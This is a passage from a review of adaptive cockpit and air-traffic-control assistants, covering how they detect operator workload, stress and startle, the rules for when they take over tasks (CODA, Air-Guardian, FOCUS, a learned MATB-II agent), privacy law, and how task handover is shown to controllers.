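
| Study | Participants and states | Same people | New people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProtoGIB-Workload* | 48 people, rest or multitasking | 96% | 81% | 50% |
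| *ProtoGIB-Workload* | 36 people, rest or mental arithmetic | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| *ProtoGIB-Workload* | 8 air traffic controllers, five levels of workload | 82% | 29% | 20% |
| *DMG-GCN* | 21 air traffic management students, three levels of workload | – | 80% | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | 35 pilots in real flight, lower or higher workload | 0.79 | 0.60 | about 0.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 35 pilots in real flight, lower or higher stress | 0.85 | 0.61 | about 0.5 |

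The 29% for real controllers is the most discouraging figure, and the twelve other methods that *ProtoGIB-Workload* tested on the same data scored lower, at 20 to 26%. The result may be too pessimistic, because the classifier had only seven other controllers to learn from and had to distinguish five levels from one second of EEG at a time.

*DMG-GCN* did far better with students, but its three levels differed in more than workload. Participants could read the key information on the screen at the lowest level, had to remember what they heard at the middle level, and also did mental arithmetic at the highest. A classifier could separate these levels by detecting reading or arithmetic, which would not help it identify an overloaded controller in ordinary traffic. The researchers also standardised each student's data separately before testing, so the method used some information about the new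 person. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* cites a similar figure for pilots, 82.6% on people left out of training, but in a simulator.

The flights in Xu and colleagues' study come closest to working conditions, and the scores for new pilots were only a little above chance. The scores for familiar pilots are probably too high, because overlapping windows from the same manoeuvre could appear in both training and test data. When the researchers held out a whole manoeuvre instead, the results were unstable because they had only four manoeuvres per pilot. They think the most plausible near-term use is debriefing after a flight.

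The classification problem in this study was harder in one respect than in the others. The labels removed the average effect of each manoeuvre, so the classifier had to detect whether a particular pilot found a particular landing harder than expected, while most studies classify only whether the task was hard. This is also more useful, because an assistant can learn from flight data that the aircraft is landing, but it needs sensors to learn how the pilot is coping that day.

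Russell (2005) had already reported a similar range in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, with accuracies between 59 and 91% for neural networks that estimated several kinds of mental load in people controlling simulated combat drones. The tasks and tests differ too much to say how far the field has advanced since.

### Telling startle from surprise

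Some assistants, such as FOCUS, the cockpit prototype for a startled pilot, look for a reaction to a sudden event. Startle is a bodily reflex to something abrupt and intense, such as a bang, followed by a stress response if the threat persists. Surprise is a reaction to something unexpected, and it may be calm.

The difference between startle and surprise seems to matter for performance. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) put 26 professional pilots through eight scenarios in a moving simulator, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall alarm. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Their answers were about 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant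 effect after adjusting for startle and scenario. The work an event caused mattered more than either. In the engine failure, which the pilots had to counter by hand, answers were about a quarter of a second slower than in a normal take-off, after adjusting for both ratings.

Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, tried to separate the two automatically. They used recordings of 34 people with no flying experience, who spent seven minutes on flight-like tasks: monitoring gauges, tracking a target, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Five minutes in, half heard a 100-decibel noise, and the other half saw a reversed video effect on the screen that lasted until the end. Sensors recorded heart activity, the pulse at the ear, skin conductance and breathing. For each signal, the researchers calculated simple features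 such as the mean, maximum and number of peaks.

The best method trained one classifier per signal and took a majority vote. It distinguished startle from surprise with 85.7% accuracy, using ten seconds of data. The best single signal in that window, the pulse at the ear, reached 75.7%. When the classifier also had to recognise a calm period before the event, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 33% for guessing.

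These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they rest on only 17 examples of each state. The researchers tested the classifiers on a fifth of the examples. For startle against surprise that is about seven, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by 14 percentage points. They also tried four window lengths and three types of classifier, and the main figures come from the best combinations. A bigger problem is that everyone in the startle group heard a noise and everyone in the surprise group saw a reversed video, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish hearing a noise from coping with a reversed video, rather than startle from surprise.

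Real events also tend to cause both startle and surprise. Across Chen and colleagues' scenarios, more surprising events were more startling, with a correlation of 0.82. A system that has to choose one label would therefore often identify only one of the two reactions at best. The researchers extracted the seconds around an event whose timing they already knew, whereas an assistant in a cockpit has to watch for hours in which nothing startling happens.

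### When overload is rare

In work with long quiet periods, overload is rare, so even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and a detector has 90% sensitivity (it catches 90% of overloaded minutes) and 90% specificity (it stays silent in 90% of the others). Out of 1,000 minutes, 50 are overloaded, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also raises false alarms in 95 of the 950 normal minutes. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are true.

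Silence is much more reliable. The detector is silent in 860 minutes, and only 5 of those are overloaded.

The detector in this example is better than most real ones. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, about 17% of alarms would be true. If both were 60%, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues' scores for new pilots correspond to, 7% of alarms would be true, hardly better than picking minutes at random. For 90% of alarms to be true while the detector still caught 90% of overload, its specificity would need to be about 99.5%.

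The effects of rare overload can be hard to see in laboratory studies, which usually give each level of workload about the same amount of time. If overload fills 5% of a shift, accuracy is a poor guide, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 95% of the minutes. Confidence values can also mislead. If a classifier was trained on data in which half the minutes were overloaded, a reading of "90% likely" corresponds to a probability of only about 32% on that shift. Designers can correct for this if they know how common overload is, but that varies between sectors and times of day.

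The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. If it offers to handle a transponder code when the controller's workload is normal, the controller only has to glance at the offer, but taking over a task without asking is more disruptive.

### Predicting strain from the work ahead

Sensors can show strain only once it has begun. The model that Cañas and colleagues built for CODA tries to predict it from the traffic on its way. One program uses current traffic data to forecast the tasks that the controller will face, and the model compares the mental resources those tasks will demand with the resources the controller will have left:

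workload = demanded resources / available resources

A result above 1 means overload. The model measures both quantities in "equivalent flights", a count of aircraft weighted by how complicated each one is to handle. A flight counts for more if it is climbing or descending, is off the standard routes, or may cross another aircraft's path.

Demand also depends on how the controller is working. With few aircraft, controllers can compare every pair. As traffic grows, they think in terms of standard routes and look for flights that deviate from them. In congestion they simplify further, which loses some efficiency. The model therefore assigns less complexity to a given number of aircraft in its congestion mode than in its modes for lighter traffic.

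Available resources start at 1.3 times the sector's peak capacity and stay there for ten minutes. After that, fatigue reduces them, according to the formula

A(t) = A(t − 1) × k × e^(−D × t)

where A is available resources, D is demanded resources, t is time and k is a constant. Heavier demand and more time on the task both speed up the loss. A quiet spell after a busy one restores some of it. Stress temporarily adds resources, 20% for a sudden jump in demand, 30% for sustained congestion and 40% for an emergency. When the stress ends, resources fall faster than before.

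For example, if a sector has a peak capacity of 10, the controller starts with a capacity of 13. An hour later, fatigue has reduced this to 11, and demand jumps from 4 to 12. Without stress, the workload would be 12/11, or 1.09, which is overload. But stress from the sudden jump raises capacity by 20% to 13.2, which lowers the workload to 0.91. The model thus assumes that stress makes a controller cope better for a while, but worse later.

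A forecast like this gives the assistant time to act before the controller is in trouble, and it needs no electrodes. It also tracks the demands of the task separately from the state of the person, as Miller and Dorneich wanted. But the model leaves out sleep and time of day by design, so it assumes every controller starts the shift at full strength, even one who hasn't slept, which sensors might detect. In a first test with three controllers, the model predicted workload and fatigue better than stress and vigilance.

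### Limits on monitoring staff

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, a term broad enough to include heart rate and EEG. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

The ban does not cover some of the monitoring in this section. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotions, and gives the example of a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Forecasts that use only traffic data are also outside the ban because they involve no biometric data. However, the preamble lists surprise as an emotion, so a cockpit system that detects it would probably need the safety exception. The Act does not mention mental workload or settle whether stress is an emotion.

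The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly. They limit safety to the protection of life and health, and exclude general monitoring of stress levels at work. An assistant that estimates a controller's stress in order to take over routine tasks when a sector is full has a good claim to the exception, but an employer who used the same estimates to track how staff were coping from month to month probably would not. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further duties that start later than the ban.

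General data protection law also applies. Physiological recordings can count as health data, which the EU protects more strictly. Regulators are also sceptical of an employee's consent, because it is hard to refuse an employer.

Grzeszczuk and colleagues, whose paper draws on first-hand experience of controlling traffic at a busy airport, acknowledge that operators may fear constant monitoring will be used to evaluate and get rid of them. They suggest introducing monitoring gradually and openly, and giving staff something in return. For example, recordings of where controllers look to detect fatigue can also be used to improve workstation layout.

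Openness may not be enough, because an employer could use data on when people are overloaded to see who is overloaded most often. If the assistant uses its readings only to adapt from moment to moment, the employer could commit in advance to deleting them within minutes. But debriefing after a flight, which Xu and colleagues consider the most realistic use for now, requires someone to keep the record and go through it with the pilot.

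## Deciding when to help and how much

An assistant with an estimate of the operator's state still needs a rule for what starts the help (the trigger), how much help to give and when to stop. CODA's designers have published their rule for air traffic control in enough detail to work through by hand, and doing so shows some consequences that they probably did not intend.

### Four kinds of trigger

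The simplest trigger for help is a specific event. For example, an assistant could take over routine handovers to other sectors whenever a pilot declares an emergency. This needs no sensors, and controllers can memorize the list of events. But trainees and veterans get the same help, and the assistant doesn't step in when a dozen ordinary requests arrive together, because none of them is on the list.

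Measuring task demand, such as the number of aircraft or unfinished tasks, detects that kind of build-up. It also lets the assistant predict workload, as the model of Cañas and colleagues does from forecast traffic. But it doesn't account for differences between operators, and ten aircraft may be comfortable for one controller but too many for a colleague who slept badly.

An assistant can also react to performance, for example to missed radio calls. Performance matters most, but it is often a late signal. Skilled people work harder to keep their performance up, so mistakes may appear only when they can't work any harder, and in safety-critical work a single mistake can be the accident the assistant was supposed to prevent. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes one approach that tracks how often a pilot's errors lead to unsafe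 situations, and another that calculates risk from measurements such as the aircraft's speed and its distance from obstacles. The risk calculation can give earlier warning, but an aircraft navigating by camera may not be able to measure its distance from an obstacle.

Operator state can in principle reveal strain while performance is still good, but it reveals little about the cause. Marsman and colleagues therefore included among their fourteen adaptation strategies for CODA that the assistant should consider whether the controller's actions are working, so that it can distinguish effective from ineffective stress. A stressed controller whose plan is working may need no help.

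### CODA's rule

Veyrié and colleagues combine task demand with operator state in a four-layer design. One layer collects traffic data and logs the controller's tasks, another estimates and predicts the controller's mental state, a third chooses how much initiative the assistant should take, and the last is the interface.

The choice depends on three indices:

- T, for traffic, covers the number of aircraft and how complicated their paths are.
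- L, for task load, covers chores that are pending or under way.
- M, for mental state, combines estimates of workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness. A higher value means a greater need for support.

Each index is Low, Medium or High, which count as 1, 2 and 3, and each has a current value and a predicted one. For any index X, the assistant calculates

S_X = wc·Xc + wp·Xp

where Xc is the current level, Xp is the predicted level, and the weights wc and wp add up to 1. The overall score S is the largest of the three results, S_T, S_L and S_M.

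The assistant switches between three modes depending on the score. In Manual, it monitors and informs, and the controller keeps every task. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take specific tasks and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts taking tasks without waiting for approval, but notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. It can take over only routine chores.

The modes differ in who acts first, and the number of tasks transferred depends on which are eligible at the time. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because more would make it harder for controllers to remember what the assistant does in each, while an on/off switch would allow nothing between suggesting and acting. Marsman and colleagues had also set a limit on help. The assistant should never hold more work than the controller could safely take back if the system failed.

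The paper gives the form of the switching rules but no values. The example below uses invented numbers, with weights of 0.6 for the current level and 0.4 for the predicted one.

| Change of mode | Score needed | For at least |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Light | 2.0 or more | 2 minutes |
| Light to Strong | 2.5 or more | 2 minutes |
| Strong to Light | 2.1 or less | 4 minutes |
| Light to Manual | 1.5 or less | 4 minutes |

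Stepping down requires a lower score than stepping up (hysteresis), so a score that hovers around 2.0 does not switch the assistant back and forth between Manual and Light. The minimum durations, or dwell times, stop brief spikes from changing the mode.

To enter Strong, the assistant must also have a confidence in M of at least 0.7, a value invented for this example. Below that, it leaves M out of the score and relies on traffic and tasks.

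### A sector that fills up

Suppose traffic builds up and then thins out, and confidence in M stays at 0.8. Each cell shows the current level, the predicted level and the resulting score. The readings are invented, and each holds until the next row.

| Minute | T | L | M | S | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual |
| 5 | 1, 3: 1.8 | 1, 2: 1.4 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1.8 | Manual |
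| 8 | 2, 3: 2.4 | 2, 2: 2.0 | 1, 2: 1.4 | 2.4 | Light from minute 10 |
| 12 | 3, 3: 3.0 | 2, 3: 2.4 | 2, 2: 2.0 | 3.0 | Strong from minute 14 |
| 20 | 2, 1: 1.6 | 2, 2: 2.0 | 2, 1: 1.6 | 2.0 | Light from minute 24 |
| 26 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 2, 1: 1.6 | 1.6 | Light |
| 30 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual from minute 34 |

At minute 5, the forecast of heavy traffic is not enough to trigger help. With equal weights, the traffic score would already be 2.0, and the first offers would come at minute 7 instead of minute 10. But giving forecasts more weight also leads to more offers of help for traffic that never arrives.

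At minute 14, the assistant starts taking chores although M is only Medium. The gate checks only whether the estimate of the controller's state is reliable, so even if the assistant were 90% confident that the controller was relaxed, heavy traffic would still move it to Strong. That may be acceptable for a few transponder codes, but it doesn't match the paper's example, in which the assistant moves to Strong when traffic and task load are high *and* the controller has little capacity left.

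From minute 26, the sector is quiet and only M keeps the assistant in Light. Because the level of help depends on the highest of the three indices, any one of them can raise it, but all three have to fall before it drops.

Suppose the controller's headset slips at minute 16 and confidence falls to 0.4. The assistant leaves Strong at once. Veyrié and colleagues write that it should then be limited to Light or stay in Manual, depending on the safety policy, but their list of transitions also moves it from Light to Manual when M becomes unavailable. Under a literal reading of that list, a loose electrode would leave the controller without any help at the busiest moment. Two minutes later the traffic score would restore the offers, but they would stop again if the missing reading still counted as a reason to leave Light. Keeping Light available without M, as the paper's example does, seems the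 better reading.

### A strained controller in a quiet sector

Suppose instead that T and L are Low and M is High, both now and in the forecast, and that the confidence in M is 0.9. The traffic and task scores are 1.0 and the mental-state score is 3.0, so S is 3.0. Mental state alone then moves the assistant to Light after two minutes and to Strong, the highest level of automation, after four, if the clock restarts at each change.

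This conflicts with the paper's own table of the three indices, where high M "can support escalation when T and/or L also indicate demand". The formula has no such condition and nearly does the opposite. M has the most influence when demand is low, because it changes the score only when it is higher than both T and L. If traffic is already High, M adds nothing to the score and matters only through the gate.

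M alone should arguably be enough to trigger help, because a controller who is falling ill may struggle with five aircraft, and catching that is a large part of the reason for measuring operator state. But M also includes drowsiness, and a drowsy controller on a quiet night shift probably needs more to do. None of the three modes can give the controller more to do than Manual does, so help triggered by drowsiness would take work away instead. The harm would probably be small, since a quiet sector has few chores to take and the controller can refuse.

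One fix would be to count M only when the traffic or task score reaches a minimum, such as 1.5. The assistant would then stay in Manual in the quiet sector and could alert the controller instead. Averaging the three scores would also keep it in Manual there, since the average is 1.67. But a High traffic score with the other two Low gives the same average, so the assistant would also stay in Manual during some busy periods.

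Taking the maximum also accumulates errors. If each index wrongly read High in 5% of minutes, independently of the others, at least one would do so in about 14% of minutes. Dwell times filter out many of these errors only if the errors are brief.

### Sixteen rules for 729 situations

Three indices, each with a current and a predicted value at one of three levels, give 3⁶ or 729 combinations. That is too many to review one by one, so the designers also fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions that ends in a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone. They give the example of limiting the tree to four questions in a row, which allows at most sixteen endings.

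A hypothetical branch might check whether current traffic is High, then whether current task load is at least Medium, and increase automation if both are true. These two conditions cover 162 of the 729 combinations, and the assistant can show them to the controller as its explanation.

The tree needs fewer rules because each path ignores some readings. A path with four questions can use at most four of the six, and the invented branch increases automation whether the controller is strained or relaxed. But a safety analyst can read sixteen rules in a few minutes, and would spot a branch that led from high M straight to "increase" more easily than the same behaviour in a formula that takes a maximum.

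The tree is mainly for checking the policy before use, and the score runs during operation. As a further check, the designers asked project partners, students and expert controllers what the assistant should do in particular situations, and collected 215 judgements. These could cover at most 30% of the combinations. Veyrié and colleagues treat them as data for tuning the thresholds and do not claim that controllers would accept the result.

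The prototype that four controllers tried in March 2025 was much simpler than the published policy, so the trial's results don't test that policy directly. According to CODA's *D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025), the prototype would propose handing over whole flights between five and two minutes before each one entered the sector, and a controller at a second console would play the part of the AI. Reading data live from the simulator made it unstable, so the team recorded the controller's tasks separately on a tablet. Bonelli's *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (2025) describes two levels of autonomy: one where the controller had to approve each proposal, and one where the system assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

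Bonelli also lists supporting the controller's thinking as a third way to share work, for example by analysing information in a busy sector. The National Academies committee judged that AI which improves people's understanding of events is the least likely to leave them out of the loop. Both versions of CODA mostly respond to high demand by taking work away from the controller.

### Letting a computer learn the rule

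The alternative to writing a rule is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward over time. It normally learns by trial and error, which is hard to justify with people doing dangerous work. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) instead trained their program on recordings from nine people using MATB-II, a NASA simulation in which one person tracks a target, watches gauges and lights, manages fuel and answers radio calls. The program could automate one of these tasks at a time.

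The reward was a weighted sum of bonuses for good performance and penalties for bad. The agent also lost points when the person was idle and whenever it automated anything. These penalties gave it an incentive to leave work to the person, which CODA's score does not provide.

Before testing the agent with people, the researchers used the recordings to estimate how well it would do with different information. With task data alone, its estimated improvement over random choices was about 81% of the improvement with both task and physiological data. With physiological data alone, it was 8%. With only an estimate of the person's workload, the agent did slightly worse than random. These estimates come from nine people's data, but they suggest that information about the operator's state is more useful as a supplement to task data than as a trigger for help on its own.

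Nineteen people then took part in the live test. Each did two 52.5-minute sessions, which alternated between low, normal and excessive workload. In one session they had a rule-based agent. When its workload estimate indicated overload, it automated the task farthest from the one the person was working on. In the other session they had either the learned agent or a version of it that kept learning during the session.

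| Average result | Rule-based | Learned | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, in pixels | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures in watching gauges and lights | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| Failures in managing fuel | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Failures in answering the radio | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Workload, rated during the session (1–5) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0–100) | 61 | 56 | 65 |
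| Trust, rated during the session (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| "I can rely on the AI", rated afterwards (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

No agent was best at every task. The learned agent did well on tracking and gauges, but the simple rule was clearly better at fuel. Fuel needs steady attention, and both learning agents seem to have neglected it under pressure. The tracking result may not reflect good timing, because automation performed each task almost perfectly. Automating tracking more often, as the learning agents did, would therefore reduce the error even if the moments were poorly chosen. The gauge result is better evidence of good timing, because the learned agent automated that task less than any other and still had the fewest failures.

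Participants rated their workload lowest with the learned agent, both during the session and afterwards. Their trust ratings were less consistent. The learned agent scored highest during the sessions, but the version that was still learning did best on most of the questions asked afterwards. Agreement with the statement "I trust the AI" was almost the same for all three agents. No participant used both the learned agent and the one still learning, so differences between those two may partly reflect who was in each group.

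Participants also found every agent hard to predict. They rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that it was difficult to tell what the AI would do next. The average was 4.3 for the rule-based agent, 4.4 for the learned one and 3.9 for the one still learning. A rule may be hard for the person working under it to understand even when its designers can state it in one sentence.

The study compared ways of adapting, but it had no live condition with fixed automation and no learned agent that worked without physiological data. It therefore can't show that adapting to operator state was what helped. A learned policy is also harder to audit than CODA's score, where a log can record which index crossed which threshold. The decision tree is a compromise, since a computer fits it to examples but people can still read it.

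### Comparing where the pilot and the machine look

Air-Guardian, built at MIT, uses the pilot's gaze rather than an estimate of workload to determine when to take over. Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to fly by imitating two hours of expert flights through a simulated canyon. An algorithm finds the parts of the image that most influence the network's steering, and an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. When the pilot is looking far from those parts, the network takes over the controls.

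To compare them, the system reduces each pattern of attention to a single point, its weighted centre:

d = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of a pixel and wᵢ is its importance. For an invented example along one line of the image, suppose the network gives a weight of 3 to position 10 and a weight of 1 to position 20. Its centre is (30 + 20)/4, or 12.5. If the pilot is looking at position 40, the distance is 27.5, and with a threshold of 15 the network takes over. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the other way, but the text makes the intention clear.)

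A single point is a crude summary of where the network attends. If the network attended equally to obstacles on the left and right, the centre of its attention would fall in the empty space between them. The researchers chose a type of network that tends to concentrate on the goal, partly for this reason. They note that other types would need measures beyond the distance between centres.

Six people without training in the task flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. They crashed in 46% of the rounds without it and 23% of the rounds with it. In a second test, six people steered a real drone towards a red camping chair. They flew more slowly and stayed closer to the direct line with the guardian.

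Air-Guardian's trigger has an advantage over an index like M because it relates the operator's state to the task. A pilot looking at the wrong part of the scene has a specific problem that the network may be able to fix. But the method assumes that the network's attention is on the right part. The researchers used untrained people because their network was no better than a professional pilot. An expert who looked away for a good reason could lose control of the aircraft to a less capable system. The pilot's attention can also match the network's while the pilot steers badly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check the pilot's commands in that case and so cannot fully guarantee safety.

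The halved crash rate might also have little to do with attention. Whenever the network took over, a fairly competent autopilot replaced a novice, which could have prevented crashes even if the takeovers had been timed at random.

### When help removes its own trigger

As Miller and Dorneich warned, an assistant guided by signs of strain may hand work back too early, because its own help has reduced those signs. Under CODA's rule, this can happen repeatedly. In the earlier example of the strained controller in the quiet sector, with the same invented thresholds, the assistant enters Strong and takes the chores. M then falls from High to Medium now and Low in the forecast, a score of 1.6. Because that is below 2.1, the assistant drops to Light after four minutes. If the controller is too preoccupied to approve its proposals and the chores come back, M returns to 3.0, and two minutes later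 the assistant enters Strong again. If M responds immediately, the cycle takes six minutes, so the mode changes twenty times in an hour although nothing about the sector has changed.

Dwell times only slow this cycle. Hysteresis can stop it, but only if the threshold for leaving Strong is below the score that remains while the help is working. Here that score is 1.6 and the threshold is 2.1. A threshold of 1.5 would end the cycle, but the assistant would then keep the chores until M was Low and forecast to be no higher than Medium. More effective help makes this trade-off worse. If the help brought the score down to 1.0, the lowest possible, the score could never reach a threshold low enough to end the cycle.

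Taking the maximum protects against oscillation when traffic is the trigger. When the assistant does the chores, the same aircraft remain in the sector, so T keeps the score high while L and M fall. The protection was weaker in the prototype because, when the controller handed over a flight, the system removed it from the traffic used to predict mental state and recalculated. Accepting help could therefore immediately lower the predicted need for it.

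Marsman and colleagues wanted CODA to avoid frequent changes, and noted that the maximum acceptable frequency still needs scientific backing. Learning does not automatically solve this problem, since the reward that Singh and colleagues used has no penalty for switching.

A more direct remedy is to estimate what the demand would be without help. This is fairly easy for task load, because the assistant can include the chores it has taken on when it calculates L. If the controller has three chores and the assistant has four, L should be based on all seven. Mental state is much harder to correct, because sensors can only measure the controller's strain with help, so a model has to estimate what the strain would be without it.

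## Handing tasks over and explaining the change

An assistant can help by taking over work, by changing what the operator sees or hears, or by helping the operator calm down. Each of these requires some effort from an operator who is already struggling. When the assistant takes over a task, the operator has to know that it has done so and be ready to take the task back. The operator only has to glance at a highlighted instrument, but has to pay attention to a breathing cue for several breaths.

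One assistant can offer several kinds of help. The assistant in COGPIT, a 2003 cockpit project that Causse and colleagues review, could warn a disoriented pilot, suggest a correction or temporarily take control, depending on how impaired the pilot was.

Other assistants leave every task with the operator and change only the information they present. FETA, an eye-tracking assistant, compares a pilot's gaze with recordings of sixteen experienced airline pilots flying approaches and landings in a simulator. If the pilot neglects the airspeed for too long, FETA gives a spoken alert to check it. In a test with five professional pilots, the alerts drew their eyes to the right instruments. Workload and speed errors rose slightly in easy landings, but the pilots tended to hold their heading more accurately in harder ones. Schwerd and Schulte later reduced needless alerts by also using flight data,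 so that an alert sounds only if the neglected instrument matters at that moment. *AdaptiveCoPilot*, the preflight assistant, can switch its guidance between text, images and sound, and adjust how much information it gives at once.

### FOCUS and the startled pilot

FOCUS (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024), the European prototype for a lone pilot who has been startled, points out information the pilot has missed and tries to calm him. A green glow around the cockpit screens and a green light in the cockpit brighten when the pilot should breathe in and dim when he should breathe out, in ten-second cycles. A wristband vibrates once a second to imitate a calm heartbeat.

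FOCUS keeps a score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot looks elsewhere, depending on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. When the score drops below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the instrument, and a more urgent one follows if the score keeps falling. The box disappears when the pilot glances at the instrument.

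The breathing step comes from pilot training. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* sets out a routine called Unload, Roll, Power, in which pilots first breathe and relax their muscles, then say what they see, hear and feel, and finally think ahead. The routine can't suppress the startle reflex, but it aims to shorten the disruption. Halldale's *First Look* reports a survey of airline pilots who had learned a comparable routine, the Reset Method. About 39% had used it after a real startle or surprise, and nearly all of those found it useful. Pilots most valued the breathing and checking on their colleague. A pilot flying alone has nobody to check on, so FOCUS can replace only part of the routine.

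Five professional pilots tried FOCUS in an Airbus A320 simulator after about 20 minutes of training. All five flew an approach in which lightning struck the aircraft and disconnected the automation, and three also flew a take-off in which cargo broke loose. Kirwan describes FOCUS as detecting startle automatically, but Duchevet and colleagues had not yet built that part, so the experimenters simulated it.

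The lightning startled and surprised the pilots as intended, with average ratings of 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise on a scale from 1 to 10. The calming functions did less well. Pilots said they had little attention to spare for breathing while they dealt with the failures, and one noticed the light only during its last cycle. None of them noticed the vibrating wristband during the exercise, although all had felt it in training. One pilot saw this as its advantage, since it added nothing to his workload, but the trial couldn't show whether it calmed anyone.

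The highlighting was more popular. One pilot had missed a change in speed and was glad of the prompt. Another said he would have checked the same instruments anyway, but the boxes saved him time. But boxes piled up when pilots didn't look at everything, which left them unsure where to look first. The eye tracker also repeatedly failed to register glances at the heading, so a red box stayed on the screen while the pilot was looking straight at it.

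Overall, the pilots welcomed FOCUS and found it easy to understand, but they were unsure whether it reduced the harmful effects of startle. The trial couldn't settle this, because Duchevet and colleagues describe no comparison flights without the assistant. It was useful for finding faults in the design before a larger trial. To find out whether FOCUS speeds up recovery, researchers would need to startle comparable pilots with and without it, and measure how soon they regained control and noticed what had failed.

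Little evidence has appeared since. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the European Commission's page for the project behind FOCUS, lists a second validation report covering each of the project's prototypes. But Causse and colleagues, who include three of the FOCUS designers, cited only the trial with five pilots when they reviewed the assistant in 2025, and still described automatic startle detection as future work. They summarised the feedback as positive and left out the pilots' doubts about the benefit. Two of the designers have since worked on detection with Sharma and colleagues, whose classifier has the weaknesses described earlier.

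### Which tasks CODA may take

CODA, the assistant for air traffic controllers, helps mainly by moving tasks, so its designers had to decide which ones it may have. Veyrié and colleagues let a task qualify only if it meets five conditions:

- It does not create, change or replace an instruction that matters for separation or safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on the distance between aircraft.
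- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it and reverse it.
- Nothing about the traffic, the radio or coordination with other sectors makes it unclear whether the assistant should have it.

The same task can therefore fall on either side of the line.

| Task | May qualify | Stays with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Speed change | To smooth the flow of traffic | To keep aircraft apart |
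| Direct route | To shorten a flight that has no conflict | To solve or avoid a conflict |
| Transponder code | Routine change | Change during an abnormal situation |
| Standard arrival route | Routine assignment | Assignment while the order of arrivals is unstable |
| Transfer to the next sector | Routine preparation | Terms still under negotiation |

Detecting conflicts always stays with the controller, and CODA may not take over any flight involved in a known or suspected one.

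The line often depends on the controller's intentions, which CODA can't fully determine. A controller may be holding back a speed instruction on purpose to keep several landing orders possible, or may foresee that two aircraft will get in each other's way before any software counts them as a conflict. CODA can wrongly classify the pending task as routine. Veyrié and colleagues rely on the controller to refuse or take back the task in such cases. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it requires the controller's attention when the assistant has stepped in because attention is short.

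When the prototype "takes" a task, the task moves to the assistant's side of the screen, and the assistant becomes responsible for managing it. This doesn't authorise CODA to issue instructions that affect separation or to communicate with pilots without restriction. For some tasks, the assistant's help consists of a reminder or a prepared entry, so the number of tasks it takes may overstate how much work the controller is spared.

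### Showing who has what

CODA's screen shows each flight as a card, with its tasks attached, in either the controller's column or CODA's. A timeline beside the columns shows what is due soon. When CODA proposes to take a task, it places the card between the columns. In the strongest mode, CODA takes the task unless the controller objects, so how long the controller has to object is very important.

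The designers worked this out with controllers in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Thirteen people from outside the research team took part: eight controller instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience, three student controllers and two engineering students. The early prototype allowed five seconds for a veto. Controllers in the last workshop said this was much too short, and that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. A controller in the middle of a radio exchange could easily miss the five-second window. The workshop controllers also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time until CODA had started on it. After that, taking a task back does not undo what CODA has done, and the controller has to correct it through normal procedures.

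The controllers also asked for early warning of changes in CODA's mode. They plan about five or six minutes ahead, and one thought that three minutes' notice would be uncomfortable. They wanted a symbol beside any value that CODA had changed, and CODA's information on the radar screen instead of on a separate display. The designers see a risk in full integration, because a controller might mistake CODA's suggestion for information from an established system.

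The controllers wanted to see what CODA was doing, but they didn't want constant explanations. The final design displays a short notice when something changes and gives the details on request. Each notice is meant to cover what changed, which flight it affects, why it changed now, what happens next and what the controller can do about it. The controllers wanted even less detail about their own mental state. A "FATIGUE" alert was enough, as long as they could look up the rest. They also suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller is overloaded or tired, which could help but would send the data to someone with authority over the controller.

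Controllers also said they would not use an assistant that they had to keep checking, but they wanted to use assistants only moderately so that they would not lose their skills. These demands are hard to meet together, because people are tempted to use an assistant all the time if it works well without checking.

These are sensible requirements from people who know the work, but only two controllers attended the last workshop, where most of the specific figures came up. Fifteen seconds is a starting point for testing. The workshops did not measure whether the columns, notices or vetoes help anyone control traffic.

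### Consent and explanation in an Army experiment

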